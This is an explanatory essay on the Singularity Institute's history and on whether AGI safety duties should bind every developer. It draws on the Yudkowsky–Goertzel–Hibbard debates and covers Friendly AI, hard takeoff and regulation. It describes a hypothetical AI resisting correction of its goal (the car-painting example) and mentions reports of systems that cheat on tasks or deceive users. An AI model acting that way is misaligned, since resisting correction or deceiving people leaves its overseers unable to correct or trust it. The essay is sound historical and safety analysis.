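# Should AI safety obligations bind every organisation building AGI, or only the Singularity Institute?

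## What was the Singularity Institute, and who else was building AGI?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that set out in 2000 to build a machine smarter than people, but it became known for advising that nobody should build one before working out how to make it safe. It still exists, and since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

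In the Singularity Institute's first decade, only a few other groups were openly trying to build AGI. The Institute argued with them on mailing lists, helped fund one of their projects, and later ended its involvement in that project. In those arguments, they repeatedly discussed but never settled whether any duty to make AGI safe falls on everyone who builds it or only on the Institute, which took on that duty voluntarily.

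### From building AGI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. Some months earlier, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had proposed creating an institution to bring about the Singularity, meaning the arrival of intelligence greater than our own. MIRI wrote in a January 2024 strategy update that the aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a greater intelligence would also have better morals. On that assumption, there is hardly a safety problem to solve, and every year of delay is a loss.

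Safety was on the Institute's agenda nearly from the start. The mission on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, according to Timelines Wiki, was to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky was already giving talks on the subject in the autumn of 2000. His notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the Institute's long-term purpose as designing and teaching the "seed AI" (an AI able to understand and rewrite itself) that would become the first AI beyond human level. It also mentioned that the Institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. The Institute did change its view of how hard safety would be. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the Institute, described the effort of making an AI Friendly as small compared with the effort of making an AI at all.

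By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky lost that confidence between 2000 and 2003. The Institute then turned most of its research to what is now called alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI's goals to match what humans value. By 2010 its research group was doing no practical AGI work, though its 2013 mission statement still allowed for implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

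In December 2012 the Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, adding that researchers had said they felt awkward about working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. It also said that the mission had not changed.

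The Institute made a bigger change in 2023, when it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It began as one of several organisations building AGI, with its own safety programme. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI everywhere, which would bind all of those organisations.

### AGI, Friendly AI and hard takeoff

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy researchers working on other kinds of AI, so he asked friends for alternatives, and his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel acknowledges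 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that a researcher named Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished the field from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on "engineering general intelligence in the short term". By that definition, an organisation is an AGI developer if it is trying to build AGI, even if it is nowhere near succeeding.

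Friendly AI was the Institute's name for an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. The Institute later added to the definition that the AI's benevolent motives must stay stable while it improves itself, and this condition accounts for most of the technical difficulty. The 2001 introduction has an example from a car factory. In it, a capable, self-modifying AI has one absolute goal, to paint cars green, and the factory decides to switch to red. The AI can predict that it would paint fewer cars green if its goal changed, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. The Institute's remedy was to build the AI to treat its goals as probable rather than certain, as something it learned from people who may have made a mistake and may correct it.

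An AI that holds its goals as absolute would also resist having the remedy installed, so the programmers have to add it early. The Institute compared this to the Y2K bug, which was easy to prevent by storing four-digit years from the start but expensive to fix later. The Institute therefore had a reason to approach other developers while their systems were still primitive.

A hard takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability, driven by an AI improving itself. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one, which could design a cleverer one still. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes two opposing effects on the speed of this process. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy ones go first,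 so the rest are harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, growth accelerates. MIRI granted that the rate is hard to estimate and gave several reasons to expect a high one. For instance, if software is what holds AI back, then by the time somebody solves the software problem there may be enough cheap hardware to run many copies at high speed.

With most technologies, a careless maker hurts some people, other makers learn from it, and a regulator or a better competitor steps in. A hard takeoff would leave no time for that. The first AI able to do AI research as well as people might become superintelligent before researchers or governments had adequate safety measures ready, and it would have whatever goals its makers had managed to give it. Everyone would have to live with the result, including people who had never heard of the project, so each developer's design decisions matter to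 everyone. The Institute's own caution would protect nobody if a less careful project built such an AI first.

In an October 2000 email, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel seemed to have in mind an AI that grows more intelligent slowly and keeps working inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely or, failing that, that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The second request is more interesting because a developer could agree to it without accepting the forecast.

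### The other builders

Goertzel appears most often on the other side of these arguments. In the late 1990s he ran Webmind, a New York company that aimed to build a general AI, where Legg worked for a time and Pennachin led research and development. Webmind closed in 2001. Goertzel went on to Novamente LLC, and he and Pennachin were the chief architects of its Novamente AI Engine. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who later edited the field's journal, was developing NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. He bet that general intelligence could come from a single logic designed for reasoners that are always short of knowledge and time.

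In 2001 the Institute knew of only one project advanced enough to take the first steps towards Friendliness, though it warned that "where there is one today, there may be a dozen tomorrow." By that count, a common standard adopted that year would have applied to about one project, which may be part of why few people saw the matter as urgent.

The AGI field was somewhat larger than it looked. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, that they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. He learned this at a workshop that he and the futurist Bruce Klein held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free, and the two men, mostly Klein, covered the costs from their limited personal funds. An annual conference followed from 2008. Goertzel acknowledged that a main goal of this organising was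 to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own work, and he also wanted the conferences to stay neutral about which approach to AGI was best.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's declared goal was AGI, and it soon had far more money than Goertzel or Wang had been able to raise.

Much of the debate took place by email. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a list for discussing superintelligent AI and other extreme prospects of future technology, and its first message dates from February 2000. It was moderated and favoured advanced topics. Yudkowsky (2002) described it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The AGI list, which grew up around Goertzel and his colleagues, had more members who were designing systems. The two lists shared many members, and an argument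 that began on one could easily continue on the other.

### The Institute pays for an AGI project

In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from software Novamente had released. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for eleven interns to work on it that summer. Goertzel had the title of Director of Research at the Institute, from September 2007 according to Timelines Wiki, but he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

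Goertzel is also the source for the account of the parting. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), he wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" once Michael Vassar took over the leadership from Tyler Emerson, around the beginning of 2009. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. After some delay, Goertzel gave up a title that had become meaningless and stayed on as an adviser. He described this as perfectly ordinary for a small start-up and said that the Institute had been good to him. This is one man's account, published while he was still on friendly terms with the people involved, so it may make the parting sound a little smoother than it was.

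In 2008 the Institute was helping to pay for a practical AGI project that had no proof of safety. Two years later, readers influenced by the Institute were filling the comments on Goertzel's blog with the claim that such a project would kill everybody if it worked, and some told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. Whatever standard the Institute held other developers to in 2010, it had not made its own funding conditional on that standard in 2008.

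### What "obligation" could mean

People in these exchanges said that a developer "must" or "should" make its AI safe, and they often meant different things by it.

A moral obligation binds people whether or not they have agreed to it, and those who ignore it are blamed. Goertzel's commenters had this kind of obligation in mind. One of them compared going ahead with AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

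A professional obligation is something competent people in a trade expect of one another. Structural engineers, for example, expect to see load calculations. Someone who ignores the obligation loses standing, collaborators or funding. The Institute's 2001 introduction reads like an early attempt at such a norm. The Institute argued that any project whose architecture is general enough to represent correctable goals should probably use them, because doing so takes little extra work. It excused projects too simple to do this, regardless of what their founders claimed about them.

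States impose legal obligations, and courts enforce them. At first, the Institute did not want any. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard (2003) quoted that line in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* and called the Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error.

Someone can consistently accept one of these obligations and reject another. The Institute could press Friendliness on other projects while opposing a law that required it. Goertzel called the ethics of AGI a "Very Important Problem" but refused the particular duty his critics wanted to place on him. People often talk past one another because they have different obligations in mind. Someone who hears "every developer must prove its system safe" as a call for legislation will reply that legislators would botch it, which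 doesn't address a claim about who deserves blame.

No founding text addresses the question directly, either. It comes up in the remarks that Yudkowsky and Goertzel traded on SL4 in 2000, in the guidelines for developers that the Institute published in June 2001, in Bill Hibbard's criticism of those guidelines two years later, and again in the quarrel on Goertzel's blog. The participants were usually arguing about something else, such as how fast an AI would improve or whether anyone could prove it safe, and some of them changed their views over time.

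The group of organisations building AGI has changed even more. In late 2026 the main developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with DeepSeek and Alibaba among the leading Chinese ones. In 2001 a duty on all AGI developers would have applied to a few researchers who mostly knew each other, but now it would apply to some of the richest companies in the world.

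## Did the Institute want its standard to bind other projects?

The Institute wanted every serious AGI project to make its AI Friendly, but it didn't want anyone to force them to. Yudkowsky defended this position in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a paper the Institute launched on 15 June 2001. Most of the paper is about how to design an AI's goals, but in the closing chapter, on policy, he explained why the conduct of other projects matters and why he preferred persuasion to regulation.

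The Institute's effort to persuade others began well. As chief technology officer of Webmind at the time, Goertzel was the kind of person it hoped to reach. He wrote an endorsement for the front of the paper, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years.

### What the Institute asked of others

The paper was background for a shorter document, the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI", which contained the Institute's design recommendations for people building AI. The Institute had made a version public by April 2001, when the journalist Declan McCullagh covered it on his mailing list. Leitl (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, forwarded part of McCullagh's email exchange with Yudkowsky.

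The Guidelines were technical, and several of the recommendations concerned how an AI should learn its "supergoal", the top-level goal from which it derives all the others. Recommendation 3 dealt with changes to the content of that goal. Recommendation 5, which referred to the programmers' intentions, was that the AI should model the causal process behind its own creation. Hibbard complained that the Institute had never rigorously defined the important words, including "valid", "good" and "mistaken". A wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit itself and claim to be following the recommendations.

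Yudkowsky asked more of the Institute than of other projects. He wanted it to aim for "supersaturated Friendliness", which meant giving an AI all the safety structure and moral content that a mind of its intelligence could usefully hold, long before it needed them. A charity could do this, but a company has products to sell and less time to spare. A company also may not want its data-mining software to raise moral objections to business decisions, such as telling the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly.

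So he recommended a lighter standard for companies. They should build each structural safety feature one stage of development before the AI needs it. For instance, a company would make its AI's goals correctable while the AI was still too simple to resist the change. For the moral content, companies should follow a "90/10" policy and implement the tenth of it that produces nine-tenths of the effect.

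The aim was forward compatibility. Yudkowsky thought no commercial system was likely to threaten humanity in April 2001. But a company that kept all its AI's goals in one unified system could easily convert it to another design later, whereas unifying goals scattered through the code would be much harder.

The commercial standard applied to any company that "seriously believes" its project has a serious chance of going beyond human intelligence. This excuses a developer that underestimates its own system, which makes it an odd way to decide who has a duty. Yudkowsky thought, for example, that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko, the first AI program of its kind. The only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb would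 ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the equivalent question for Eurisko. Lenat presumably didn't expect his program to overtake him, so the 2001 standard would have placed no obligation on him.

The Institute hoped eventually to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would help other projects with their safety systems. This person would see all the Institute's safety research but stay off its development team, and so could sign whatever confidentiality agreements the other projects required. In 2001 the Institute's only expert on Friendliness was Yudkowsky, who could give advice but couldn't sign such agreements because he expected to lead the Institute's own AI project. A company that wanted his advice on unfinished work would have had to show it to a competitor who hadn't agreed to keep it confidential.

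### Ten projects or a hundred

Yudkowsky's argument about other projects starts from the claim that the more computing power researchers have, the less clever they need to be to build an AI. In March 2001 a single chip could perform around a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. He pictured the intelligence required as a slowly descending line, still far above human ability, and the current AI projects as peaks beneath it, with AI arriving when the line touches the highest peak.

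Yudkowsky argued that faster hardware reduces the intelligence needed to build an AI, but does little to reduce the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which he saw as a problem of architecture and understanding. At first, anyone brilliant enough to build an AI is more than brilliant enough to make it Friendly. Later, with enough computing power, any good hacker could build one, including people who could never have solved the safety problem, and eventually somebody might do it by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that waiting makes things worse, and that the best time to create a Friendly AI is shortly after AI first becomes feasible.

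He then predicted that work on Friendliness would add at most 10% to the programmer-hours a project needed, even if it was racing for the Singularity. If he was right, differences in funding or talent would matter much more, and a careless project would gain little by leaving safety out. The prediction came from his own theory of how to build a Friendly AI, and he had no finished project to check it against.

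The prediction holds only while computing power is just about sufficient for AI. Once there is a large excess, developers can use directed evolution, generating many candidate programs and repeatedly selecting and varying the best. Yudkowsky thought an evolved AI would be somewhat harder to make Friendly than a designed one. He also thought the evolution would run so fast that moral content would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped that work would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that humanity might then be all right with ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

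He gave no calculation for those figures, but a simple example shows why the number of projects matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 95% chance of keeping to the standard, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten do so is about 60%. For a hundred projects it is about 0.6%. Real developers watch and copy one another, so their choices aren't independent. Still, if a single defector can win, a level of compliance that looks reassuring in one developer is far too low across a hundred.

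Yudkowsky argued that the more projects share the lead, the more it matters that the whole AI community is aware of Friendly AI. He likewise thought that if money matters more than brains, safety depends on how widely AI researchers accept a workable theory of Friendliness.

### Why he preferred persuasion to law

Yudkowsky considered two policies of the same general kind as a legal ban on cheating, and marked both with a minus sign. Such a ban is the obvious response if one cheat can ruin things for everybody.

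Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity should give up certain technologies altogether. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we". He argued that even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing until AI came within reach of a state that ignored the ban, then a faction, then a lone hacker in a basement. As a test case, he wanted to see the whole planet relinquish nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He also expected even a failed ban to do harm, because it would drive AI projects out of public view and give the lead to people who cared less about safety.

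His objection to regulation was mainly about competence. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", usually along the lines of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. A legislator who thinks of AI as an enemy to be restrained will see correctable goals as a loophole and close it. The law would then forbid the designs he considered safe, which is much worse than having no effect.

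He was equally doubtful about a review board of distinguished scientists, but he gave a fair account of when one could do some good. The board wouldn't have to understand Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as there were enough leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. The question was how much damage the board would do by imposing its ideas on the other projects. This concession matters more than he seems to have noticed, because he thought humanity might not survive a field of a hundred leading projects, and that is also where a mediocre review board is most likely to find a project less competent than itself.

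He favoured "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and then trying to speed it up. For the Institute, this meant running its own Friendly AI project, spreading the theory and persuading other projects to adopt it. Every person or project won over by selective support does some good immediately, whereas a campaign for a law does none until it has enough political power to succeed.

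### The comparison with modular code

Politics aside, Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could enforce Friendliness, even with a correct theory. He compared it with the Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology. Under one of them, a self-replicating device that carries the instructions for its own manufacture should encrypt them, so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint. An inspector can check that fairly easily and could, with more effort, check whether an AI project uses certain structures in its goal system. But the theory also required that the AI and its programmers not become adversaries, and that the programmers not fool themselves when they explain to the AI why its goals are right. It's hard to imagine how an inspector could check either requirement.

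A law requiring Friendliness would therefore, he argued, be like a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that can each be understood and changed separately. A programmer who grasps the idea will try to write modular code and can learn to do it better. If a programmer doesn't grasp it, a law can at most produce code that looks modular and probably isn't. He complained that AI research already had plenty of such superficial resemblance, as in systems advertised as having the same parallel neural architecture as the human brain, which an earthworm's brain has too. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could also objectively verify.

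This argument is strong against a law requiring AI to be Friendly, but much weaker against less ambitious laws, because hardly any safety law guarantees the result it aims at. Building codes don't prevent every collapse, but people are still better off with them. A law could require developers to run certain tests before switching on a more powerful system, or to report the results, and a court could check whether they had done so. A developer might comply and still build something dangerous, which is a reason to want other safeguards as well as the law.

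Yudkowsky's alternative was informal pressure from people who could judge freely how well a project was doing. He allowed that a list of design features, test problems and performance metrics might help them, so long as it wasn't their only tool. Knowledgeable colleagues would probably detect fake modularity more often than a court would. But they would need access to the project's work, and the project would need to care what they thought, neither of which is likely if the project has decided to cheat. Hibbard's main reply, that corporations and governments would give their AIs self-serving values unless regulation stopped them, addresses the same weakness.

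Yudkowsky had a stronger argument when he warned that politics would slow down a theory he still expected to improve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness is. He joked that the new text should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that it had taken two days. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the Guidelines the Institute's "previous" ones and agreed that the newer theory had got rid of the undefined terms. If Congress had written the Guidelines into law in 2001, the law would have been out of date within three years. A company that had adopted them voluntarily would have had the same outdated design, but it could have changed it without new legislation.

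### Would the ablest researchers be the careful ones?

Without a law to make the leading project safe, Yudkowsky relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He also expected, "and hoped", that the projects nearest to a hard takeoff would be deliberately trying for one, and that these would tend to be more aware of the need for Friendliness.

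His own model exposes a gap in his case against regulation. It lists separately the intelligence needed to create AI, to invent a theory of Friendliness, to apply one, and to accept that Friendliness is necessary at all. Someone could therefore be intelligent enough to create AI but not to accept that Friendliness is necessary. His case works only if the four go together in practice, and he offered little evidence that they do.

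As of 2026, the record looks mixed. The leading developers employ very able researchers, and some of their founders worried about safety before they started their companies, so the hope that the front-runners would know about the problem had some basis. But it's hard to say how much of their lead comes from talent and how much from the computing power they can buy. In Yudkowsky's model, if money decides the race, nobody can count on the winner being wise.

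The other problem is that developers now train these systems with enormous amounts of computing power instead of writing their goals by hand. Training a neural network is not literally directed evolution, but it is closer to evolution than to the legible goal systems of 2001, in that developers select for behaviour and then have to find out what they have made. If the comparison is fair, the claim that safety takes a tenth of the effort no longer applies, and a project that skips safety work may gain a real advantage. The 2001 model may well have been better than the policy Yudkowsky drew from it.

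### The Institute gives up on persuading everyone

In a 2010 paper, the Institute rejected global restriction for a different reason. AI might help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war, and it would give a competitive advantage to whoever had it. These benefits would give countries strong reasons to break a restrictive global treaty, making it difficult to enforce, so the Institute promoted Friendly AI instead. This argument would apply even to a perfectly drafted treaty, so it does not depend on the fear that legislators would write nonsense.

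The Institute also acknowledged that it was too small to do all the necessary research and said it hoped to "get the ball rolling". It wanted others to study, among other things, international cooperation over AI and how to avoid an arms race that the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. The Institute had already considered the problem of a cheating project in 2001, and by 2010 it was treating it partly as a matter of diplomacy.

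Around 2012, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong suggested in *Publish AI Research Guidelines* that the Institute tell other AI researchers which lines of work were useful for Friendliness and which could only help somebody build an unFriendly AI. To the contributor, it seemed much easier to persuade researchers to change direction than to quit. But somebody would have to understand every major area of AI research well enough to judge it, and it wasn't clear whether the document should name the most dangerous lines of work or leave them out. Someone replied that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, was believed to be working on something similar and planned to involve the Institute. Neither person mentioned the guidelines for developers that the Institute had published in 2001, which suggests that they were little remembered, although they covered how to design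 an AI's goals rather than what to research.

By October 2013 Yudkowsky had stopped relying on persuasion. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of a meeting between him, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and three sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research that anyone could use. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not handling the problem and probably wouldn't start, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

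He said he had never had much hope of going to "a random AGI project" thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and making its AI safe by showing its developers some results. The project that succeeded did not have to be MIRI's own, but its developers would need to have worked from the very beginning with far more concern than he saw in any existing AI project. He added that MIRI was gathering people more to do research than to influence somebody else.

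"Never" is a little strong, since he had once planned to hire an evangelist. But the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in 2001 he was talking about reaching projects early, while their systems were primitive, and in 2013 about reaching one at the last minute. By 2013 he also thought an outsider could add less to a system that somebody else had designed. In 2001 he thought developers could put the simplest of his safety structures into any existing AI with an explicit goal system. In 2013 he said that you might take individual pieces out of a large AI and use them in a Friendly one, but that you probably couldn't "slide" Friendliness on top of the whole.

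The outsiders pressed Yudkowsky on this. Amodei asked whether a statistical vision system that Google might sell within ten or twenty years would already be unsafe because it was inscrutable. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use such a component in a Friendly AI, as long as it only formed beliefs about the world and didn't decide policy. He worried much more about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system, where he thought an error could permanently distort the AI's purpose while the AI kept working well. When Steinhardt said that developers had plenty of incentive to solve part of the goal problem before AI became superhuman, Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected the answer to be the same in thirty years.

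He did say he would trust other people more, and be much more optimistic about civilisation coping, if AI caused a series of disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on a chart leading up to superintelligence. He expected a hard takeoff to give no such warning. His pessimism about other developers therefore depended partly on his forecast of how AI would progress, and someone who expected a slower rise had less reason to share it.

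Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky had overlooked a trade-off. The more technical safety research people do in advance, the later a developer can add safety to its system. Building safety in from the ground up requires the least technical work but much more outreach, because developers must be convinced before they start. Yudkowsky insisted on building safety in from the ground up and had little hope for outreach. That combination makes sense only if the first AGI comes from MIRI or a project that already agrees with it.

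## What happened when a law for all developers was proposed in 2003?

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard argued on two mailing lists that governments should regulate every powerful AI, and he drafted a rule by the end of the month. Yudkowsky rejected both the argument and the draft. He was right to reject part of the draft, but he hardly discussed the rest, which has aged much better.

Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he wrote software that turns scientific data into three-dimensional animations. He had also written a book on AI safety, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He posted his critique of the Institute's Guidelines to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May, under the subject line *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*.

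### Who chooses the values

Hibbard expected the breakthroughs in AI to come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning. He thought this would make little difference, because wealthy organisations would get the ideas anyway. Researchers would publish them, sell them or produce them for hire, or a government would seize them, as the American government had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the companies and governments that owned those computers would choose the AIs' values, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

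This was a direct reply to Yudkowsky's hope that the most advanced projects would have the brightest and therefore the most careful researchers. If Hibbard was right, even the most careful researchers could have no say. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation on the owners, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as governments stop powerful companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He worried most about AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, an unusual concern in 2003.

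His complaint that the Guidelines never defined "valid", "good" or "mistaken" is part of the same argument, since an owner could supply the definitions. He found a larger gap in *Creating Friendly AI*, whose definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate what all of them share from what is peculiar to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, so until the AI became one, its programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. The definition would therefore not constrain the owner during the years when the AI was still developing.

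### "Who gets to commit suicide"

Yudkowsky replied within hours, writing that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He thought there was "nothing to fight over".

He reasoned that nobody yet knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values. Anyone who worked it out would also know how to give an AI values that fairly represented humanity, because devising a fair procedure was easy compared with making any procedure work. Without that knowledge, developers would get an AI that didn't do what they thought they had told it to do. People competing to put their own values into an AI were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

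The argument works against a dictator who thinks an AI will simply obey, but knowing how to build an AI with fair values doesn't give a company any reason to build one. Yudkowsky's answer relied on character. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard was worried about the employers of those experts, who wouldn't need to understand the art themselves to give orders.

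The two men did agree that the largest computers were the most dangerous. Yudkowsky meant the danger he had described in 2001, that people who didn't understand what they were doing might produce an AI by brute force, but not a Friendly one.

Although his Institute had published guidelines for other developers, he also said he could not write any that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them from scratch. He would be "astonished" to get the method across even to people who gave it their wholehearted cooperation and a lot of time. He said there was "not a chance" of enforcing it on someone opposed to it.

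If that's right, no developer can meet a safety obligation by following a document, whether it comes from the Institute or from Congress. A law might still be useful. It can't make anyone understand surgery, but it can stop people who don't understand it from operating, provided examiners can identify them. Yudkowsky doubted that such examiners existed for AI.

### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics rested on mistaken assumptions about AI, and he listed six that he rejected. Hibbard responded to each one the next day.

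| What Hibbard assumed, according to Yudkowsky | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology. | He had never said "short-term". Understanding long-term effects is a key property of intelligence. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and class of AI. | Power depends on computing resources and on efficient algorithms, and powerful organisations will get the essential algorithms. |
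| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time, as everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed the training of young AIs and the evolution of AI. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything. AI morality is an easy problem, with reliable solutions that people can fully specify and understand. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
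| Government workers can look at an AI design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe. | People expect government workers to regulate nuclear designs. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AIs will be unsafe. |
| Some features of an AI make a socially important difference that officials can understand. Society has a conflict of interest with developers over them, and that conflict matters more than the developers' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense. One built for military victory may kill many people. |

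The assumption about computing power has held up best. Developers found that language models improve fairly predictably with more computing power and data, and Google researchers published the basic design of most of these systems in 2017. "Proportional" is too strong, since each further improvement tends to need several times as much computing power. But several companies now have systems of roughly similar ability, and they run them in data centres that cost billions, as Hibbard said they would.

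AI has also arrived gradually so far. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast of a hard takeoff than it seems, because he expected one to begin only once an AI could do AI research about as well as people. Developers have been giving their systems a growing share of that research, so the forecast has not been settled.

Later evidence counts against the idea that AI morality is easy to specify, or that an official could judge it from a system's design. Developers train their systems and then test them to learn how they behave, and they have reported systems that cheat on tasks or deceive users. Those reports are also evidence against thinking of AIs as mere tools. An official can still test how a system behaves, but this is a more modest job than the one in Yudkowsky's list.

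Conflicts of interest have also appeared. Governments, companies and the public already argue about whom an AI should obey, what it should refuse to do and whether armies may use it. No event has settled whether these arguments matter more than having competent people in charge.

Hibbard could give up several of the assumptions and keep his conclusion. He still needed owners to have some influence over what their AIs value, and inspectors to have some ability to check those values, but neither had to be easy. Yudkowsky conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" for AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement, but he wasn't worried about those AIs.

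### Goertzel's diagnosis

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the two sides' underlying disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. Hibbard was exploring safeguards that suit a gradual approach to true AI, in which governments and reviewers have many chances to catch mistakes. Much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff, in which one radical insight lets a single system advance rapidly beyond the rest. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", and said this wasn't very reassuring.

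Hibbard accepted the point in a reply three days later. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because a machine would need experience to learn good judgement, as people do. Yudkowsky's guess about Hibbard's views on takeoff had therefore been closer than Hibbard acknowledged on 11 May. Hibbard also agreed that if the singularity came too fast for governments to react, regulation would be too late to matter.

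More surprisingly, he didn't want the law yet. He thought regulation would be "counter-productive" while many experiments were under way and none was near real intelligence. He expected the political will for it to come when machines began to surprise people. That timetable is sensible if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff it might be too late for a law by the time machines surprise people.

He defended regulation as the best of a bad set of choices. He argued that prohibition was technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway, and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. He put the probability of an unsafe outcome without regulation close to 1, but didn't say how he got that figure.

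The most serious objection Hibbard considered was that regulation would slow the projects that obeyed it and let a careless one win. He replied that an illegal project would also be handicapped, because it would have to hide its large computers, network access and expert staff, while legal projects could draw on the resources of governments and major corporations. He noted that the American government was then spending about $2.3 trillion a year, $0.4 trillion of it on defence, and said he could easily imagine a federal project for safe AI on a comparable scale. He called countries that might refuse to regulate "a disturbing problem", and his answer was mostly a hope that democracies would spread, cooperate and build AGI first.

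Goertzel's diagnosis explains why the two men disagreed about whether a law could work in time, but not why they disagreed about accident and greed. An AI with a badly specified goal is dangerous even if it improves slowly, and an AI with a well-specified goal that serves only its owner is a problem at any speed.

### The draft

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged others to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of AI regulation had yet managed this. The bar was lower than the one he had set in 2001, when he complained that no law could guarantee a Friendly AI.

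Hibbard sent his answer three days later. He warned that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and that professionals would need to refine his proposal. His one-sentence rule covered every machine that learned and could carry out N or more calculations a second. It required these machines to begin learning with "human happiness" as their only reward.

He defined the terms, as he had asked the Institute to do. A system learns if its responses to inputs change over time. A separate algorithm would measure human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train it on labelled examples to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

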